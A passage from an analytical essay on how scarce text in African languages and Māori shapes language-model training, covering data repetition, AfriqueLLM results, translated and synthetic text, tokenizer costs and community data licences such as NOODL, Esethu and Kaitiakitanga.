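R is a constant that researchers fit to their results. If R is 15, four passes over 1 billion tokens are worth 3.7 billion new tokens, 20 passes are worth 11.8 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 billion. If refusals remove 40% of the text, between seven and eight passes over the rest are worth as much as four passes over the whole. More passes can therefore make up for a moderate loss in the amount of text, as long as the developer hasn't already used up most of the benefit of repetition. But the maximum also falls by 40%, from 16 billion tokens to 9.6 billion.

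These calculations treat all Swahili text as interchangeable. Researchers measure the benefit by how well a model predicts unseen text from the same collection, so if a newspaper is missing from both the training text and the test, the results won't reflect its absence. New text also seems to help more than extra passes over the same text, even when the new text is slightly lower in quality. In another experiment, Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of web documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, with using a much larger set from the next 9%. By the end of training, the larger set had produced the better model.

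Repeating all the text in a language doesn't change which views are most common in it. In the earlier example of the school year, a newspaper's opt-out left two pages with the local date and five machine-translated pages with the American one. Training on them ten times gives the model 20 copies of the local date and 50 of the American one, so the American date is still more common. The developer could give extra weight to the two local pages, but it would have to know which pages were worth repeating.

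### AfriqueLLM

Developers can combine repetition with other kinds of text, as Yu and colleagues did for AfriqueLLM. They continued training open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on about 25 billion tokens, about 18.5 billion of them in 20 African languages. The rest included about 1 billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese, Arabic, computer code and mathematics, plus the 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated from English.

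One project used UniMax to give each African language up to about 1.07 billion training tokens. Its stated limit was five passes over the same text, but its token counts show no more than four. Swahili had 2.9 billion tokens available, so publishers could have withdrawn more than 60% of them without reducing the amount used. Tswana had only 92 million, which were repeated four times, so each withdrawn token would have removed four from training. Under this recipe, withdrawing the same amount of text could reduce the training data much more for a small language than for a larger one.

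The next table shows two of the models' average scores before and after the extra training, on tests ranging from translation to mathematics.

| Language | Passes over available text | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.4 | 66.8 → 66.3 | 47.3 → 68.2 |
| Amharic | 1.1 | 59.9 → 60.8 | 34.6 → 61.0 |
| Hausa | 2.1 | 57.8 → 60.4 | 24.6 → 61.7 |
| isiZulu | 3.1 | 53.7 → 57.5 | 25.8 → 56.4 |
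| Yoruba | 4 | 43.6 → 54.6 | 24.8 → 55.0 |
| Oromo | 4 | 41.4 → 54.5 | 28.4 → 55.1 |

Qwen started far behind Gemma in every language but ended at about the same level. Gemma gained most in Yoruba and Oromo, its weakest languages at the start. Training on a few hundred million tokens, repeated four times, was evidently enough to teach the models much of a language they had handled poorly.

Knowledge is harder to assess. On multiple-choice exam questions in African languages, Gemma's score rose only from 48.2% to 48.5%, while Qwen's rose from 36.6% to 46.9%. Qwen may just have become better at reading the questions. The questions are translated and cover subjects such as microeconomics and international law, so the scores don't measure whether either model learned more about life in Kano or Addis Ababa.

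Yu and colleagues also compared different mixtures of training data. With natural text alone, Gemma 3 12B improved at translation but got slightly worse at mathematics and exam questions. Adding code, mathematics and translated text raised its mathematics score from 23.8% to 30.9%. Yu and colleagues credit the translated text with part of this improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the code and mathematics. A comparison using a smaller Gemma model isolates the translated text better, because one version had code and mathematics and another had the translated text as well. Adding the translations improved the model's translation score by 0.9 points and changed the other three scores by 0.3 points or less. Translations made up only about 1% of the mixture, so this result is weak evidence of what a larger amount would do.

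Training on text in one language did little for others, so a developer who has no Wolof text can't make up for it with more Swahili text. Yu and colleagues tested a later model on languages it had not trained on, including Ewe, Lingala and Wolof. Its average score was 32.0%, slightly below the original model's 32.3%. A version that also trained on text in 30 more languages scored 48.6% and did no worse in the original 20.

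### Translated text

Translation gives a small language new sentences and can cover subjects that its own websites rarely discuss. Yu and colleagues chose ten subjects, including health, food, politics and travel. A Hausa model trained on translated pages about these subjects could learn to explain diabetes or describe a software update, which would help the many Hausa speakers who have the same questions as English speakers.

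The translated pages still contain the assumptions of the people who wrote the originals. Someone writing about food in English may assume that readers have an oven and a supermarket nearby, and a page about politics may explain the US Senate. Translating that page into Hausa adds nothing about Nigerian politics to the corpus. With enough translated text, American answers could outnumber local ones in Hausa, as in the school-year example.

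When local text is scarce, the text developers add can greatly change the training data. *BYOL* (2026) describes a method for Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, and Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand. GPT-5 first rewrites the available local text to improve it. The developers then add an equal amount of English, and the same amount again of English translated into the local language. Half of the Chichewa in the training data is therefore translated from English, and the rest may have lost some of its original style when GPT-5 rewrote it.

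A developer could reduce the problem by choosing different texts to translate. English-language newspapers in Nigeria cover many of the events that matter to Hausa speakers, and translating their reports would keep the Nigerian setting. The translated text would still come mainly from journalists who write in English, often for readers in the big cities. The approach also depends on the newspapers' permission, so their refusals could affect the Hausa corpus too.

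### Text written by models

Developers can also ask a model for new text without giving it a source text. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tests this for Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers. The paper presents the idea as a way for communities to recover some of the knowledge that commercial models gained from their writing.

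The researchers sent GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash 150 prompts per language, asking for folktales, letters, recipes, dialogues and other kinds of text. Software then checked whether each answer was long enough and in the right language.

| Model | Usable Hausa words per prompt | Usable Fongbe words per prompt | Answers identified as Fongbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 155 | 57 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 1.4 | 63% |

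The software identified all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa answers as Hausa. In Fongbe, both models often switched to other languages, and prompts that banned French worked best. The setup may explain part of the gap between the models, because the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash can use some of those on hidden reasoning. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably produce better text.

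GPT-4o Mini produced about 32,000 usable words in the two languages for less than 10 cents. At that rate, a million words would cost around $3, whereas arranging a contract with the Kano newspaper cost $50,000 in the earlier example. Cheap synthetic text could therefore make developers even less willing to pay small publishers.

The quality of the text that $3 would buy is much less clear. No native speaker judged the text, and Adjovi and colleagues did not train a model on it. The software could identify a passage as Hausa but could not check whether its grammar was natural or its facts were right. One of the prompts, written in English, was for a traditional folktale in which a clever tortoise outsmarts a lion. A language detector would accept either a story that Hausa families tell or an English fable in Hausa words.

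A model can only write from what it has learned and what the prompt provides. It can't report last week's council meeting in Kano, and if it has learned that school starts in September, the school stories it generates will probably start then too. Training on those stories would reinforce that pattern. Fluent synthetic text may still improve a model's grammar or help it express in Hausa what it learned from English text, but it doesn't replace the missing reporting. Yamada notes that human writing has gained a premium because of concerns about model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on model output.

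Local writers could supply some of what the model lacks. Speakers could provide notes on a wedding or a court case and have a model turn the notes into several kinds of text. The new information would come from the speakers, and someone would have to find and probably pay them.

### The cost of tokens

A language can remain at a disadvantage even after a developer finds more text in it. The tokenizer, which the developer builds before training, gives common strings of letters their own tokens and breaks rarer ones into pieces. If the developer builds it from a sample with little Hausa, the tokenizer will split many ordinary Hausa words into several tokens. A developer who later continues the model's training usually keeps the same tokenizer, which splits the extra Hausa text in the same way.

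Suppose a Hausa article takes twice as many tokens as its English translation. A user who pays by the token then pays twice as much to process the Hausa version, and the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, holds only half as much Hausa as English. Similarly, 1 billion tokens of training text contain only half as much writing in Hausa as in English.

Doubling the number of tokens normally about doubles the cost of training, because developers cut training text into passages of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many passages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), a study of 774 multilingual training runs, likewise calculates training cost in proportion to the number of tokens. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang et al., 2025) says that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost, but that holds only for the part of the computation in which the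 model compares every token in a passage with the others, and only if the passages themselves become twice as long.

It is uncertain whether extra tokens also make models less accurate. Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with exam scores in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. More tokens per word was associated with lower scores in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. As they point out, languages with little training text also tend to have inefficient tokenization, so the shortage of text could explain much of the pattern. Tokens per word is also an imperfect measure. The single isiZulu word "ngiyakuthanda" means "I love you", so it can reasonably take more tokens than a typical English word.

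The results also suggest that a model can improve a great deal without a new tokenizer. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 use essentially the same tokenizer, but R1, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 67.1% in the African languages, while V3 averaged 54.0%. R1 still scored 23 points lower in those languages than in English, and better reasoning doesn't reduce the number of tokens in a Hausa question.

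Developers can fix the tokenizer most easily before training, by giving small languages more weight in the sample they build it from. Chung and colleagues built a separate tokenizer for each of their sampling methods and found that more even sampling left more of the vocabulary for less common scripts. But the vocabulary has limited space, so English and other large languages get less of it. In the *ATLAS* experiments, models with a multilingual vocabulary needed more computation to reach the same performance in a given language, especially in English. A developer whose customers mostly write in English therefore has a commercial reason not to give small languages more weight.

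## Licences written by language communities

New recordings and texts from speakers can teach a model things that repeating or translating existing text can't, such as how people in Kano talk and what they talk about. Whoever collects this material has to choose the terms of its release. A standard open licence offers everyone the same conditions, while an ordinary sale gives rights to whoever pays. Some communities want neither and have written community licences, which let the people a dataset comes from set conditions on its use.

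In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) explain the objection to open release with an invented story based on their conversations with African researchers. Four friends spend months building an annotated corpus of 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work. A global technology company uses the corpus to build a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and start-ups can afford. Everyone had the same right to use the data, but only the company had the computers and engineers to do so quickly.

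A sale would bring in money but could also give the buyer control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, used its recordings to build a speech-to-text system. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies then tried to buy the rights, and that Te Hiku refused. One of its staff recalled that earlier generations were beaten for speaking Māori, and complained that outsiders now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

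Communities can also keep their data private. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) mentions a project that created more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The project never released them because it could not find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them. A licence that contributors trust could therefore increase the supply of data, even though it restricts use.

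### Who may use the data, and on what terms

Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024 with other African researchers. Rajab and colleagues, several of them at the South African company Lelapa AI, drew on it for their Esethu licence. Te Hiku has a family of Kaitiakitanga licences, named after a Māori word for guardianship. The last column below covers its licence for Papa Reo, an online service that processes Māori speech and text.

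| | NOODL | Esethu | Kaitiakitanga (Papa Reo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | People and organisations in developing countries | Non-commercial users anywhere, and African companies | No automatic right to use it |
| What others must give | A payment or other benefit before use | A fee | A signed promise to avoid banned uses |
| Who decides | The dataset's provider | The dataset's curators | Te Hiku, following Māori custom |
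| After a breach | Rights end, but return if the user fixes the breach within 30 days | Rights end, and the contract binds commercial users | Te Hiku can enforce the signed agreement |

NOODL treats a country as developing if the World Bank doesn't class it as high-income. Tarkowski (2026) points out in *NOODL* that this includes China. An AI company in Shenzhen could therefore use a Kenyan dataset for free, while a public university in Lisbon would have to offer something first. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, Chinese users would have five years to comply, according to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*.

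The provider decides what benefit to ask for, such as money, access to computers or a part in building the product. To help divide any payment, the licence's designers offer a "split sheet" on which contributors record their work and agree on percentages at the start. If a developer paid $20,000 for recordings by 400 people and the sheet gave the speakers 60%, each would receive $30, so computing time for a local university might be worth more to the community than cash.

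Accounts of the licence differ on whether a local company may sell its products locally. Okorie and Omino, and also CIPIT, say that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing nations. Tarkowski reads the legal text as placing no general restriction on commercial use. If the designers' reading is correct, a start-up in Kisumu, Kenya, could sell an app for Dholuo, the local language, in London but not at home. That would defeat much of the licence's purpose, and a cautious start-up would want the question settled before it built anything.

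Esethu lets the university in Lisbon use the data for free if its purpose is non-commercial and it shares any adapted version on the same terms. Companies must ask for a commercial licence, but African companies pay no fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The Nairobi subsidiary of an American company would normally have to pay under this test, but might be able to use the data for free under NOODL's test, which is based on location.

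All income from commercial use under Esethu must be spent on more data in isiXhosa or another African language. The first speakers received a fee, and later income is meant to fund more paid recording work rather than royalties for them. The published extracts of the commercial agreement give its two parties control of the money and contain no mention of a vote for isiXhosa speakers.

Te Hiku's licences restrict what users may do more than where they may do it. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that nobody may use Papa Reo for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building Māori corpora. The ban on building corpora also appears in Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool. Without this ban, a developer could run hours of Māori radio through the tool and train a competing model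 on the transcripts. People who use Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, keep their recordings on their own phones unless they choose to share them. Te Hiku becomes the guardian of any shared recordings and may use them to improve its own models.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* offers access to users whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. This lets Te Hiku refuse a use that nobody foresaw, but outside developers can't be sure in advance which uses it will allow. Te Hiku also calls the licence a work in progress, so the terms may change.

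### Enforcing the terms

Okorie and Omino acknowledge that once a dataset is publicly available, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the licence terms, let alone take action against them. They want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets. Without one, a developer that keeps its training data secret would be hard to catch, and few language projects could afford to sue a company abroad.

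Public licences also work only if the user needs permission. Where a statutory exception allows the copying, as in Japan, a developer may be able to ignore the licence. A signed agreement gives the community a separate claim for breach of contract, although Singapore's exception overrides contract terms that forbid the copying. Because Papa Reo is a service, Te Hiku can also stop giving a user access, whereas nobody can recall a dataset that a developer has already downloaded.

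Dataset owners can get some of the same protection by making people register before they download. Hugging Face lets owners record requests for access, so a community would at least know who had its data. Registration adds delay and paperwork, which deter honest researchers too.

### Recent African collections

Standard open licences remain popular for new African language data, partly because funders ask for them. According to Tarkowski, funders typically require CC0. Okorie and Omino want funders to let grantees choose the licence.

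African Next Voices, one of the largest recent collections, used a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation to record about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The project planned to make the recordings openly available. Google funded WAXAL, a collection of speech in more than 20 African languages, and released it in early 2026. The African institutions that collected WAXAL's recordings own them but have little say over who uses them, because the release is open. Van Gassen found conflicting licence statements for WAXAL, so even the open terms are unclear.

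Masakhane, the network that lost access to JW300, has used open licences for its own work. Okorie and Omino list a Creative Commons attribution licence for three of its projects, covering translation, names in text and Nigerian languages. The licence for a fourth, MakerereNLP, also requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. All four licences set the same terms for a large foreign company as for a student in Kampala.

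Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, supports both open and conditional release. Its Common Voice project collects recordings from volunteers and releases them under CC0. The project held more than 30,000 hours in over 180 languages by mid-2025, according to IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), the transcript of a United Nations forum session. Speakers at the session described a change of mood among language communities. Mozilla has since added the Data Collective, a platform where communities can share datasets while keeping ownership and control.

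The first dataset released under NOODL was DhoNam, a collection of Dholuo speech listed on the Data Collective. A team at Maseno University in Kenya led the work, and people who had helped make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. DhoNam was still the only dataset under NOODL when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. Mozilla and Meta helped pay for the research behind the licence, and Meta is one of the large companies that would be asked to give something back under its terms.

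Esethu's first dataset is also small, with 10 hours of isiXhosa speech from eight people reading articles from a South African government magazine. When Rajab and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on part of it, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, though the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. The licence gives the curators control of the recordings, but the views in them are mostly the government's, so a community licence can't by itself make a dataset represent how a community thinks.

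### Whether speakers have a claim

Advocates of community control start from the premise that speakers have a claim to their language data. Speakers kept many of these languages alive while governments suppressed them. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also includes a right to control oral traditions and literature. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, or treasure. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds Māori authority over taonga, and many Māori now count data among them. But Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

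Community licences are easier to justify for new collections than for newspapers and web pages that other people wrote. People who record themselves for a shared project may set conditions on those recordings. One objection is that nobody owns a language, but this only rules out a claim to control everything in that language. About five million people speak Dholuo, for example, and any of them can record a story and give it away. Copyright can protect that recording, but not the grammar or vocabulary the speaker used.

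Communities also disagree about who should decide. Taiuru, a Māori writer, argues that discussions of data sovereignty have favoured licences that contradict Māori sovereignty, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original. *Enacting Kaitiakitanga* describes a research team that struggled to find a suitable guardian for data on traditional Māori healing. The best-placed organisation had no funding for the role. In Africa, researchers at Lelapa AI wanted NOODL to distinguish Africa from the rest of the world, rather than rich countries from poorer ones.

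Te Hiku has a relatively clear mandate because it belongs collectively to five tribes. The Maseno workshops obtained the agreement of people who had worked on the dataset. That is probably enough to decide what happens to their own recordings, but it is weaker authority to speak for five million others. It is hard to imagine a body that could speak for all 90 million or so users of Hausa, who live in several countries. A practical Hausa licence would therefore have to cover one project's contributors at a time.

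Strict control can hurt the community itself. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) warns that fear of exploitation sometimes leads people to withhold knowledge even from their own relatives, which stops it from passing to the next generation. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North, so Te Hiku put its recordings on a website it controls, where those members can hear them.

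### Whether open licences give the value away

The second premise is that open licences let outsiders take the value of the data. The four friends in the story could still use their corpus after the company copied it, but they might lose a share of the profits and the chance to sell first. Tarkowski argues that large companies can release products before local developers have found the resources to use the same data, and then crowd them out.

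Okorie and Omino cite a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court to support unequal licence terms. The court held that copyright law could not treat people with visual disabilities as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. By analogy, they argue, a licence that sets the same terms for a Kenyan research group and a global company, despite the difference between them, is unfair to the group. The analogy supports giving the group better terms but doesn't show how much the group loses under equal ones.

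Open data also helps local developers. AfriqueLLM relied on three public corpora, and its developers would have had far less text if they had needed to negotiate with every source. In *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, Lungati leans towards opening datasets to improve how AI represents people, although she fears that releasing them without safeguards lets others extract value and give nothing back.

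To meet this objection, NOODL and Esethu keep the data free for most African users, but their terms may still hinder those users. NOODL requires anyone who adapts a dataset to release the result under the same licence or a compatible one, and Esethu requires its own non-commercial terms. A Kenyan university that merged Dholuo recordings under one licence with isiXhosa recordings under the other might be unable to publish the result. NOODL also requires distributors to check a recipient's location before sending adapted data to a richer country, which an ordinary download page can't do.

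There is little evidence for displacement. The story of the translation tool is a composite rather than a documented case, and the company might not have built a tool without the open corpus. But past open releases are also weak evidence that contributors were happy to give their work away. Okorie asked workshop participants to choose licences for an imaginary dataset, and afterwards wrote that many people in the field were using open licences without fully understanding them.

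### Whether conditions bring it back

The last premise is that licence conditions will return value to speakers. There is little evidence of this from NOODL so far. Tarkowski says NOODL's system for sharing benefits is not fully developed and needs more examples of how it would work in practice.

Rajab and colleagues project that Esethu licence fees could pay for enough new recordings to expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, but their stated assumptions don't produce that result. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% each quarter. If a new hour costs as much as an old one, a year's income would buy about 1.6 hours. Reaching 893 hours would require fees of about 88 times the original cost.

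In the clearest example of a refused use, Te Hiku kept control of its archive by turning down buyers, and went on building its own tools. The refusal did not keep Māori out of other companies' products. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, can transcribe Māori, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) links to Te Hiku's critique of the model as a case of colonisation. Even if a community refuses to share its own recordings, a developer may find others online.

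Large developers may skip data that comes with conditions to avoid the cost of a contract, which also kept small newspaper archives out of commercial deals. NOODL standardises most of the terms but leaves the benefit open, so a foreign developer still has to contact each provider and agree on what to give in return. It is hard to observe whether developers skip such data, because companies have no reason to announce which datasets they ignored.

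Speakers can lose out when a developer skips their community's data. A Dholuo farmer who asks a popular chatbot about a crop disease may get a worse answer because the developer didn't use Dholuo recordings, even though the farmer had no part in setting the licence terms. The community could reduce this risk by publishing a fixed price or a short list of acceptable benefits in advance. Its bargaining power depends on how easily a developer can get similar sentences from the web or a language model, and is greatest for data with no close substitute, such as interviews with elderly native speakers.

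So far these licences cover too little text to change what language models learn. The isiXhosa recordings contain about 39,000 words, while FineWeb2 has 17 million tokens even for Wolof. Larger speech archives could matter much more. At the isiXhosa recordings' rate of about 3,900 words an hour, 1,000 transcribed hours would supply 3.9 million words. If people were speaking freely, those words would include the jokes and family arguments that scripture and translated web pages lack. For a language with only a few million words online, a developer that skipped such an archive because of its licence terms could lose more than it would from all the opt-outs by websites in that language.
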